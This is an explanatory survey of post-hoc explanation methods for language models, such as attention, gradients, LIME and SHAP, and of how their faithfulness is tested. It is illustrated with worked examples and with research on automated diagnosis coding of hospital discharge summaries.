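# Post-hoc explanations of language models in medicine and law: faithfulness and the cost in accuracy

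## How explanations after the fact are made and tested

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or missing words. Researchers have adapted such models to assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, estimate whether a patient will die in hospital, answer medical exam questions and forecast court rulings. The output is usually a label, a probability or a short answer. The model computes it using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can read a reason for the output directly from them.

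A doctor who doubts a risk score, or a lawyer who doubts a forecast, will want a reason for it. Most of the reasons available are post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the output and leave the model unchanged. An explanation may take the form of colored words in a discharge summary, a highlighted paragraph of a judgment, or a few sentences generated by the model to justify its answer. Whether it shows what drove the output is an open question in each case. A separate question is whether developers can make a model explainable without making it less accurate, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of explanation.

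### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work in natural language processing (NLP) had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would give the judge no reason to look further, and they thought it might be the worst outcome in this case.

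Asking physicians whether an explanation looks right tests only its plausibility, not its faithfulness, because a physician who could see whether it matched the model's workings would not need it. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the answers with highlighted punctuation less convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

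They also argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's computation, so somebody can always find an input on which it misleads. Knowing how faithful a method is for a particular model and task is more useful than a yes-or-no judgment.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, applied the two terms to large language models and added a third, truthfulness, which means agreement with external facts. In medicine, it is easy to mistake truthfulness for faithfulness. A model can correctly explain why a rash and a fever suggest measles even though it chose "measles" because of the order of the answer options.

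### Scores for words

The largest family of methods produces attributions, which are scores meant to show how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so in practice each token gets a score.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design in which each layer recomputes the representation of every token as a weighted sum over all the tokens. Because the model already computes these attention weights, they are a convenient source of explanations, with a high weight read as a sign of importance. A high weight at the position of "pain" need not mean that the word mattered, however, because after a few layers the representation there has already absorbed information from neighboring words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations, named this mixing as the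 likely reason why attention is not in general a faithful explanation, though whether it is faithful remains disputed. A transformer also has many sets of attention weights, and there is no agreed way to merge them into one score per word.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges the numerical representation of a token by a tiny amount. It describes the model's behavior only in the immediate neighborhood of the text. If the model is already certain, the output may hardly respond to a nudge, and a decisive word can get a score near zero. Integrated gradients are an attempt to repair this. The method starts from an uninformative baseline b, moves in k steps to the actual input x, computes the gradient at every step and averages:

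IG(x) = (x − b) × (1/k) × Σ ∇f(b + (i/k)(x − b)), summed over i = 1 to k

Here f is the model's output and ∇f its gradient. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used k = 50, which makes one explanation take about fifty times as much computation as a plain gradient. Their tests suggested that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile.

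Occlusion, a cruder method, removes or masks one word at a time, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If a note mentions the same finding twice, deleting just one mention may not change the output, so both look unimportant.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed removing many words at once. Their method, LIME, builds a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the original model around a single text. LIME generates many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the original model on every copy. Each copy gets a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ is a width that the user sets, so closer copies count for more. LIME then fits a linear model, a sum with one coefficient per word, by minimizing the weighted squared difference between the sum and the original model's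 outputs. The coefficients are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it readable.

An explanation can reveal a flaw in a model that its accuracy alone does not show. In one demonstration of LIME, a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time. LIME traced its decisions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

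LIME's weak points are its sampling and its use of a linear surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the surrogate involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained.

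SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the parts of the text one at a time, in some order, and noting how much the output changes when part i enters. The Shapley value of part i is the average of that change over all possible orders. With M parts, and S standing for any set of s parts that does not include i, this comes to:

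φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)], summed over all such sets S

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores must add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no information. A missing part must score zero. If a model changes so that a part contributes more, that part's score must not fall. Computing the scores exactly is slow because M parts have 2ᴹ subsets, more than a million for a sentence of twenty words. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. Since most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, SHAP averages over other values those parts might have had.

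### "Denies chest pain"

Two correct calculations can give very different results, even for a three-word note such as "denies chest pain", treated here as two parts, "denies" and "chest pain". Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 0.20 with neither part, 0.20 with "denies" alone, 0.80 with "chest pain" alone and 0.10 with both. These numbers are invented, but a model that handles negation properly would behave roughly like this.

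| Part | Change if it enters first | Change if it enters last | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "denies" | 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 | 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 | −0.70 | (0 − 0.70) / 2 = −0.35 |
| "chest pain" | 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 | −0.10 | (0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = +0.25 |

Occlusion removes one part from the complete note, so it measures only the effect of adding that part last. When the note already contains "denies", adding "chest pain" lowers the risk from 0.20 to 0.10, so its occlusion score is negative. The Shapley value averages this change with the 0.60 increase from adding "chest pain" to an empty note, and the result is positive. A physician with the occlusion scores would conclude that the mention of chest pain lowered the estimate, while a colleague with the Shapley values would conclude that it raised it, though both calculations are correct. The Shapley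 values add up to −0.10, the difference in estimated risk between the full note and the empty one, whereas the occlusion scores add up to −0.80, which does not match any change in the model's estimate.

LIME and gradient methods can match or approach either the Shapley values or the occlusion scores, depending on how they are applied. With equal weights on all four versions of the note, LIME gives the Shapley values, −0.35 for "denies" and +0.25 for "chest pain", but its linear fit predicts a risk of 0.275 for the full note, while the model's output is 0.10. As the weights shift towards the versions closest to the full note, the coefficients move towards −0.70 and −0.10. The sign on "chest pain" therefore depends on σ, a setting that few readers of the explanation will hear about. If the output between the four known values follows 0.20 + 0.60c − 0.70dc, with d for "denies" and c for "chest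 pain" running from 0 to 1, then the plain gradient at the full note equals the occlusion scores, and integrated gradients from the empty note equal the Shapley values.

The words in "denies chest pain" affect the output in combination, and a list with one number per word cannot show this. Jacovi and Goldberg identified the underlying assumption, common to all heat maps, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which is false here. Treating "denies chest pain" as a single unit removes the disagreement between occlusion and Shapley (both give −0.10), but someone then has to decide in advance which words belong together. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration of a flu diagnosis, "no fatigue" is already one feature.

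### Highlighted passages and written reasons

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, distinguish extractive rationales, which are passages of the input picked out as the reason for an output, from abstractive rationales, which refer to the input in free text. The simplest way to get an extractive rationale is to compute attributions and keep the highest-scoring words. This method is post-hoc in the strict sense.

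The alternative is to build the selection into the model. In a design that DeYoung and colleagues tested, one network selects some of the words and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. They regard such rationales as faithful by construction, because the second network receives no other input. But this doesn't explain why the first network, which had access to the whole text, chose those words. If the first network has in effect already settled the answer, the selected words serve less as a reason for the label than as a way to pass it to the second network. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe this as a mismatch between the information people expect from an explanation and the information it provides.

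Stated reasons are explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. Jacovi and Goldberg discussed an early version, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, and observed that such training aims at plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Herrera gives the same warning about today's large models, which were trained on far more human justifications than that generator.

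When a language model gives reasons for an answer, it matters whether it writes them before or after the answer. The model produces text token by token, computing each token from all the text so far. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it, and at best they report what did. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before it answers, so it is part of the input from which the model computes the answer and may well influence it. A chain of thought is therefore not strictly post-hoc, and asking for one can change the answer and hence the accuracy. Experimenters can also alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. A chain of thought may still be unfaithful, because the model might have given the same answer whatever it wrote beforehand. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that the fit between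 such reasoning and the output remains unclear.

A hospital or court's access to a model determines which of these methods it can use. Many of the strongest models are closed commercial products, and the vendor keeps the weights. Customers send text and receive text, sometimes with probabilities.

| Explanation | What it requires | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | The model's internal values | No |
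| Gradients, integrated gradients | The weights, to compute derivatives | No |
| Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP | Outputs for many altered texts | Yes |
| Rationales from a built-in selector | Training a model of one's own | No |
| Stated reasons, chain of thought | A suitable prompt | Yes |

Methods that use only a model's outputs can need thousands of queries. When Ribeiro and colleagues timed LIME on a laptop, they used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one prediction, and with a commercial model each copy would be a paid query. LIME can work with a yes or no instead of a probability, but then removing words will usually leave the answer unchanged. These limits help explain why users of closed models so often settle for the model's stated reasons, which are the cheapest explanations but have the weakest claim to faithfulness.

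### Testing an explanation by removing words

Nobody knows the true explanation of a large model's output, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by ablation. If certain words drove the output, removing them should change it. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two standard measures. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m assigns to its predicted class j given text x, and let r be the rationale.

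comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency is also good, despite its name, since the rationale alone then nearly reproduces the original prediction. For attributions, DeYoung and colleagues test the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

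The note "denies chest pain" illustrates both measures. The model gives it a risk of 0.10, so it predicts "low risk" with probability 0.90. If the rationale is "denies", removing it leaves "chest pain", for which the probability of low risk is 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Keeping only "denies" gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both are good scores. If the rationale is the entire phrase, sufficiency is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness drops to 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, because the model also predicts low risk for an empty note, with probability 0.80. Any clinician would give the whole phrase as the reason, but it scores far lower on comprehensiveness than "denies" alone.

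ERASER covers seven datasets on which people had marked the supporting passages, including one of full-text clinical trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues used them to compare attributions on agreement with the human markings and on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness to the model. LIME scored higher than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human markings in five. On movie reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and LIME 0.280, while for comprehensiveness attention scored 0.129 and LIME 0.187. A method can therefore look better to people while scoring worse on faithfulness. The human markings also vary in reliability. Annotators in ERASER agreed fairly well with one another, but Herrewijnen and colleagues found that agreement on rationales is often low in the wider literature, and that few studies instruct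 annotators to mark all the relevant evidence.

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared more methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used smaller language models. On a topic-labeling task with BERT, comprehensiveness was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME, 0.44 for raw attention and 0.22 for integrated gradients. They conclude that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible, though they judged plausibility against a ranking of words by GPT-4, a commercial language model, which they had checked against a single researcher. The texts averaged between 7 and 29 tokens, far shorter than a hospital record. The result is also somewhat circular, because LIME and Shapley values are computed by removing words and watching the output, and the test does the same.

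Comprehensiveness scores can be raised without changing a model's predictions on intact text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), named after the rule that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target, did this by adding a procedure that detects whether a text has been altered and changes the predictions only if it has. On the clinical-trial dataset, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of random importance scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, stayed at 58.2. The result implies that, even without manipulation, a comprehensiveness score depends heavily on how a model treats altered text, which has no bearing on its everyday work.

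### Text unlike anything in training

Text with words removed is a problem for explanations even when nobody is cheating. A model learns to handle inputs like those in its training data, and a sentence full of mask tokens, the placeholders for removed words, may not resemble any of them. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Explaining a prediction by masking the word means comparing the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token. No training example contained a lone mask token, so the output for it depends on the network's random starting values and other settings, and so does the explanation.

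Results also depend on how words are removed. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, including deleting the words and replacing them with zeros. On one sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10 points lower with zeros than with mask tokens, even though the same words were missing. To reduce this problem, they added copies of the texts with many words blanked out to the training data. Models trained this way handled missing words much better, and the comprehensiveness scores that a random search could reach fell by up to 24 points. Because retraining changes the model, that drop may not be entirely an artifact, but it is large enough to obscure most differences between explanation methods.

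Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had earlier measured the same distortion on photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.7% of intact images, but on only 0.5% when 90% of each image was blanked at random. A new network of the same design, trained on images blanked in the same way, reached 63.5%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original classifier had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

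In the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), researchers compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets and blank the top-scoring share of pixels. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random blanking. Blanking the pixels chosen by a faithful method should lower accuracy more than random blanking does. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random blanking.

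Madsen and colleagues adapted the test to text and added a step. If a document repeats information, masking the important words leaves other copies of it in place, so they recompute the attributions after each round of masking and mask again. They report scores as percentages, with zero meaning no better than random masking. Two of their tasks used hospital notes of more than 2,000 tokens. With the same type of network, attention scored 66.5% on the diabetes task and 7.6% on the anemia task, while plain gradients scored 57.4% and 1.0%. For anyone explaining a clinical model, a good result on one diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on another. Madsen and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend any method in general.

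Retraining has its own drawbacks. The retrained network is not the one in use, so the score describes a type of model on a task rather than the copy a hospital has installed. Masking can also leak the answer. If it removes "bad" only from negative reviews, the word's presence in a review becomes a sign that the review is positive. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are.

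A later proposal, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), avoids retraining. It masks a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each training batch and leaves the other half intact. Because the finished model has been trained on masked text, one can run removal tests on the same model that will go into service. Across 16 datasets, methods based on occlusion were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. However, someone must train the model this way from the start, which no customer of a closed model can do.

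### What explainability costs in accuracy

Lundberg and Lee started from the view, which many people in the field take for granted, that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to interpret. "Performance trade-off" usually means accepting a loss of accuracy in return for explainability, and the phrase covers three situations that have little in common.

A post-hoc method does not change the model, so it does not affect accuracy. In the ERASER results for movie reviews, the F1 score is 0.970 whether the explanation comes from attention, gradients, LIME or random numbers. A vendor who advertises post-hoc explanations "with no loss of accuracy" is therefore describing something true of every post-hoc method. The drawback of such a method is that its explanations may be unfaithful to the model.

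Training a model to explain itself, or to be easier to explain, changes the model and may raise or lower its accuracy. Training on blanked copies, as Hase and colleagues did, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Madsen and colleagues, who trained on half-masked batches, reported no loss. For models that select a rationale and predict from it alone, the figures from DeYoung and colleagues are at most suggestive. The better of their rationale-selecting models reached an F1 of 0.920 on movie reviews, against 0.970 for a model with the full text, but the two kinds tied at 0.655 on a reading-comprehension task. On clinical-trial reports, the selecting model scored 0.708 and the full-text model 0.429, but this gap has little to do with explanation. The reports were too long for BERT, so the full-text model used an older technique, while the selecting model could apply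 BERT to one sentence at a time.

The remaining option is to replace the opaque model with an inherently interpretable one, whose own computation can serve as the explanation, such as a sum of visible contributions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should use such models. Whether this reduces accuracy has to be tested for each task. Calling a model inherently interpretable also does not establish that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that attention was once considered inherently interpretable too, and they want every such claim tested like any other. Even when the explanation is exact, a person cannot take in a sum of several thousand contributions.

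A surrogate model can be used to explain another model's predictions or to make the predictions itself. For example, a hospital might train a short list of rules to imitate a large model. If it acts on the large model's predictions and presents the rules as the reason, it keeps the large model's accuracy, but the rules may not describe how the large model reached those predictions. If the hospital acts on the rules' predictions instead, the rules are the exact reasons for them, and accuracy depends on how well the rules predict.

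## Assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records

When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge summary, a free-text account of the stay that often runs to more than a thousand words. A medical coder then reads it and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard catalog of diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals use these codes for billing, and health statistics depend on them. The older version, ICD-9, has about 15,000 codes, and the American versions of ICD-10 have more than 140,000. Coding by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have been trying to automate it since at least the 1990s.

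An automatic system computes a probability for every code, and a human coder accepts or rejects the most likely ones. To check a suggestion, the coder has to find the passage that supports it. With a long record and fifteen suggestions, that search can use up much of the time the system was meant to save, so developers add highlights. A highlight can be useful without being faithful, because a passage that documents endocarditis justifies the code for endocarditis even if the model relied on something else. Faithfulness matters more when the suggestion is wrong, because a convincing passage next to a wrong code may lead the coder to accept it.

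### Highlights from attention

Much of the later work builds on *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive-care records from a single American hospital. The 47,724 training summaries averaged 1,485 tokens and about 16 codes each, out of 8,922 codes in the data.

Their model, CAML, is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. It slides a window of ten words along the text and computes a vector hₙ at each position n. Every code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ, which the model compares with each position to obtain attention weights:

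α_ℓ = softmax(Hᵀu_ℓ)

v_ℓ = Σ α_ℓ,ₙ hₙ, summed over all positions n

p_ℓ = σ(β_ℓ · v_ℓ + b_ℓ)

H is the collection of all the hₙ, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. The weighted sum v_ℓ represents the document for code ℓ. The last line converts it into a probability, using learned numbers β_ℓ and b_ℓ and a function σ whose values lie between 0 and 1. Because each code has separate weights, CAML can highlight one passage for pneumonia and another for heart failure. A variant called DR-CAML also pulls β_ℓ towards a vector computed from the code's official description, which is meant to help with codes that are rare in the training data.

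Adding attention made the model more accurate. CAML reached a micro F1 of 0.539, against 0.419 for a convolutional network without attention and 0.272 for logistic regression, which adds up one coefficient per word. Micro F1 pools all the coding decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages over codes, so a rare disease counts as much as hypertension, and CAML's macro F1 was only 0.088. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated that a system that coded the 500 most common codes perfectly and got all the others wrong would have a micro F1 of 0.842 and a macro F1 of 0.052.

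To test the highlights, Mullenbach and colleagues showed a physician snippets for 100 predicted codes. Each snippet was a method's top-scoring four-word phrase with five words on either side, and the physician didn't know which method had produced it. He judged 46 of CAML's snippets informative and 22 highly informative, compared with 41 and 18 for logistic regression and 36 and 13 for the network without attention. A fourth method, which used no coding model and picked the phrase closest in wording to the code's official description, got 48 and 20. The comparison favored this method somewhat, because the researchers left out the cases (about 12%) in which it found no matching words. Even so, a method that cannot be faithful to any model did about as well as CAML, so the ratings are no evidence that CAML's highlights are faithful.

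### The dispute over attention

CAML computes its output from attention weights, but in *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed that such weights explain a model's output. Their datasets included two built from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one on whether a patient had diabetes and one on whether anemia was acute or chronic. Attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and occlusion scores, although those two agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. The predictions often hardly changed. They argued that the original highlights cannot be relied on to explain a prediction if very different highlights are compatible with it.

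Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from replaced weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set the weights from outside, separately for each text, and so had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found the result unsurprising, because movie reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings are bound to produce the same output. In their view, attention provides one of several possible explanations.

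In the simplest of their own experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the model to weight every position equally. On news topics F1 barely moved (0.964 to 0.960), and they concluded that attention cannot explain much on tasks that don't require it. On the hospital tasks F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. They then retrained the ordinary model from different random starting values and found that the attention weights for patients without diabetes varied a good deal between runs. They used this variation to argue that the replacement weights of Jain and Wallace were less extreme than they looked. The variation is not reassuring for a medical coder, because it means that the highlights depend partly on chance.

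Next they trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and tested whether each set of weights helped a simpler model that reads every word in isolation. On diabetes, the simpler model scored an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On anemia the scores were 0.931, 0.932 and 0.873, in the same order, so the alternative weights worked as well as the originals. Attention also did well on diabetes and poorly on anemia in the masking tests of Madsen and colleagues.

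Neither side won the debate outright. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and Wiegreffe and Pinter limited theirs to small recurrent networks. The debate did produce one practical suggestion, which is to rank tokens by each attention weight multiplied by its gradient. Serrano and Smith (2019), as summarized in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), removed tokens in order of importance, measured how soon the model's decision flipped, and found that this ranking was better than one based on the weight alone.

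### A readable copy of the model

One can also explain DR-CAML by training a simpler model to imitate its predictions, instead of interpreting its attention. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, built such a surrogate from 8,922 linear regressions, one per code. Each regression uses the count of each word in the summary to predict the probability that DR-CAML gives the code, so the surrogate is trained without the true codes. LIME fits a new linear model around each text, whereas these regressions are meant to hold for all records, so a reader can look up what a word contributes to a code in general.

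They compared the surrogate with DR-CAML and with logistic regression trained directly on the true codes. All the figures below measure agreement with the true codes.

| Model | Macro AUC | Micro AUC | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | Precision among the top 8 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.224 | 0.536 | 0.701 |
| Surrogate | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.142 | 0.326 | 0.483 |
| Logistic regression | 0.596 | 0.889 | 0.033 | 0.278 | 0.547 |

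The surrogate is almost as good as DR-CAML by AUC but far worse by micro F1. The results can differ this much because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For a given code, it is the chance that a randomly chosen record with the code gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record without it. F1 is calculated from actual decisions, so it also depends on the cutoff chosen for assigning the code.

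Suppose DR-CAML gives hypothetical scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two patients with pneumonia, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two patients without it. The surrogate gives them 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Both models score the patients with pneumonia above those without it, so both have a perfect AUC of 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, DR-CAML identifies both cases of pneumonia and has an F1 of 1, while the surrogate identifies neither and has an F1 of 0.

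Wood-Doughty and colleagues give essentially this explanation for the gap. They applied a cutoff of 0.5 even though the surrogate's outputs are not proper probabilities, and they left it to future work to test whether rescaling would help. But a better cutoff would not close the whole gap, because the surrogate did worse than even logistic regression on precision among the top eight codes, which does not depend on a cutoff. That metric compares different codes for the same patient, whereas macro AUC compares different patients on the same code. The surrogate's training does not guarantee that its 8,922 separate regressions share a scale, so a score of 0.4 may be high for one code and unremarkable for another.

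AUC is also a lenient measure when nearly all the possible answers are wrong. A micro AUC of 0.967 means that, on average, 3.3% of incorrect assignments score higher than a correct one. With roughly 8,900 incorrect codes per record, that is nearly 300 codes. For DR-CAML, with an AUC of 0.972, it is about 250. AUC is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the first fifteen suggestions on a coder's screen are.

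Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the surrogate "quite faithful" to DR-CAML. That is fair for rankings, since its macro AUC was 0.980 when measured against DR-CAML's yes-or-no decisions instead of the true codes. Its micro F1 against those same decisions was only 0.416, so at that cutoff it often fails to reproduce the decisions a coder would want explained. Two models can also agree on the output for different reasons. The surrogate adds up one number per word and ignores word order, so it cannot represent how "denies" changes the meaning of "chest pain", whereas DR-CAML processes ten words at a time.

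Their evidence on plausibility is thin. They had the physician's ratings from the 2018 experiment but no access to the physician himself, so they trained a classifier to predict his ratings. Its accuracy on held-out snippets was 67.2%. The classifier rated 65 of the surrogate's 99 snippets as plausible and 48 of DR-CAML's, but once they allowed for its uncertainty, the ranges overlapped (39 to 59 for the surrogate and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML).

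They also suggest that a hospital could discard DR-CAML and assign codes with the surrogate, whose explanations would then be exact. As tested, this would lower micro F1 by 0.21, a drop that is not apparent from AUC, on which the two models nearly tie.

### Matching the evidence that coders mark

For several years, there was little to judge explanations against except one physician's opinion of 100 snippets, which is a weak standard. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues released MDACE, a dataset of 302 MIMIC-III admissions that professional coders recoded, marking the text that supported each code. They also used the marks in training, penalizing any gap between a model's attention weights and the marked passages. This made the model's highlights more plausible, but marking evidence is expensive and must be repeated for every new version of the code catalog.

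In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tried to get equally good highlights without training on marked evidence. They used a modified version of PLM-ICD, a leading coding model. It has a transformer trained on biomedical articles and clinical notes, followed by an attention layer with separate weights for each code, much as in CAML.

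They first tried to make the model less dependent on irrelevant words, using three kinds of robustness training. Input gradient regularization adds the size of the gradient to the training loss, so that small changes to the words have little effect on the model's error. Projected gradient descent looks for the small change to the word representations that most increases the error, and trains the model to predict correctly despite it. Token masking looks for a small set of tokens, about 10% of the text, from which the model can make nearly the same predictions, and then trains the model to rely on those tokens alone.

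The second idea was a new attribution, AttInGrad. For token i and code j the score is

attention of code j to position i × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ‖

where xᵢ is the numerical representation of the token, fⱼ is the output for code j, ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and the bars denote the length of the result. A token scores high only if both attention and the gradient single it out.

AttInGrad combines attention with gradients because attention alone often highlights the wrong tokens. Edin and colleagues noticed that it often landed on punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, which made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the evidence that coders had marked. This probably happens because the transformer mixes information between positions. It may store the meaning of a phrase at a neighboring comma, and the final attention layer then reads it from there. Training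 doesn't favor one position over another, so the position can change each time the model is trained. The gradient part of AttInGrad traces the information back to the original token, which lowers the comma's score. AttInGrad also helps in other ways, because when Edin and colleagues set the scores of all tokens without letters or digits to zero, attention's agreement with the coders rose from 36.5% to 40.2%, but AttInGrad still did better, at 42.4%.

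They trained each version of the model ten times and tested it on 61 discharge summaries. The table gives averages. Agreement is the F1 between highlighted and marked tokens, and "no highlight" is the share of codes for which no token scored high enough. Random scores would give a comprehensiveness of about 0.03 and a sufficiency of about 0.92; lower sufficiency is better.

| Trained on | Explanation | Agreement with coders (%) | No highlight (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Coding micro F1 (%) |
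|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 67.7 |
| Codes | Input × gradient | 31.6 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 67.7 |
| Codes | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 67.7 |
| Codes, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 68.1 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 42.2 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 67.5 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 67.5 |

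Token masking with AttInGrad matches the approach of Cheng and colleagues on agreement and has better faithfulness scores, without any loss of coding accuracy. Nearly all of the improvement in agreement comes from AttInGrad, which also works on the ordinary model. Token masking adds 0.4 points, far less than the variation between training runs. It also improves sufficiency, probably partly because the model was trained on heavily masked text and the sufficiency test masks text too. That can't be the whole reason, because gradient regularization improved sufficiency by a similar amount without any masking.

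Training on marked evidence raised attention's agreement with the coders by more than five points but worsened its sufficiency score from 0.29 to 0.42. Comprehensiveness hardly changed. Highlights can therefore come closer to what experts would mark without becoming more faithful. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training mostly corrects the attention weights without changing which words the model relies on. If the model had learned to use better evidence, other attributions should also have improved, but agreement for input × gradient was 32.0% with marked evidence and 31.6% without. The sufficiency comparison calls for some caution because the scores varied widely between runs, and because Edin and colleagues criticize two earlier studies for comparing different models on a similar word-removal measure.

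Two standard methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, were impractical on documents of this length. Each took around 45 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to explain a single record, so Edin and colleagues tried them on only one trained model. On that model, agreement with the coders was 36.1% for LIME, 21.5% for Kernel SHAP and 39.9% for AttInGrad. Attention multiplied by its own gradient, which Serrano and Smith had favored, did no better than plain attention on comprehensiveness (0.77 against 0.82).

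### How good is the standard?

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, reused the trained models and examined the highlights as a coding department might. They applied AttInGrad to the best model trained with marked evidence and the best one trained without it. In roughly 80% of test cases, the model trained with marked evidence highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked, though exact matches were much rarer. The two models' highlights fell into the same category of match, from exact to none, in 74% of cases. Beckh and colleagues recommend paying for marked evidence only if exact matches are important. They also note that even the "unsupervised" method needs some marked evidence, because Edin and colleagues used it to choose the cutoff for highlighting.

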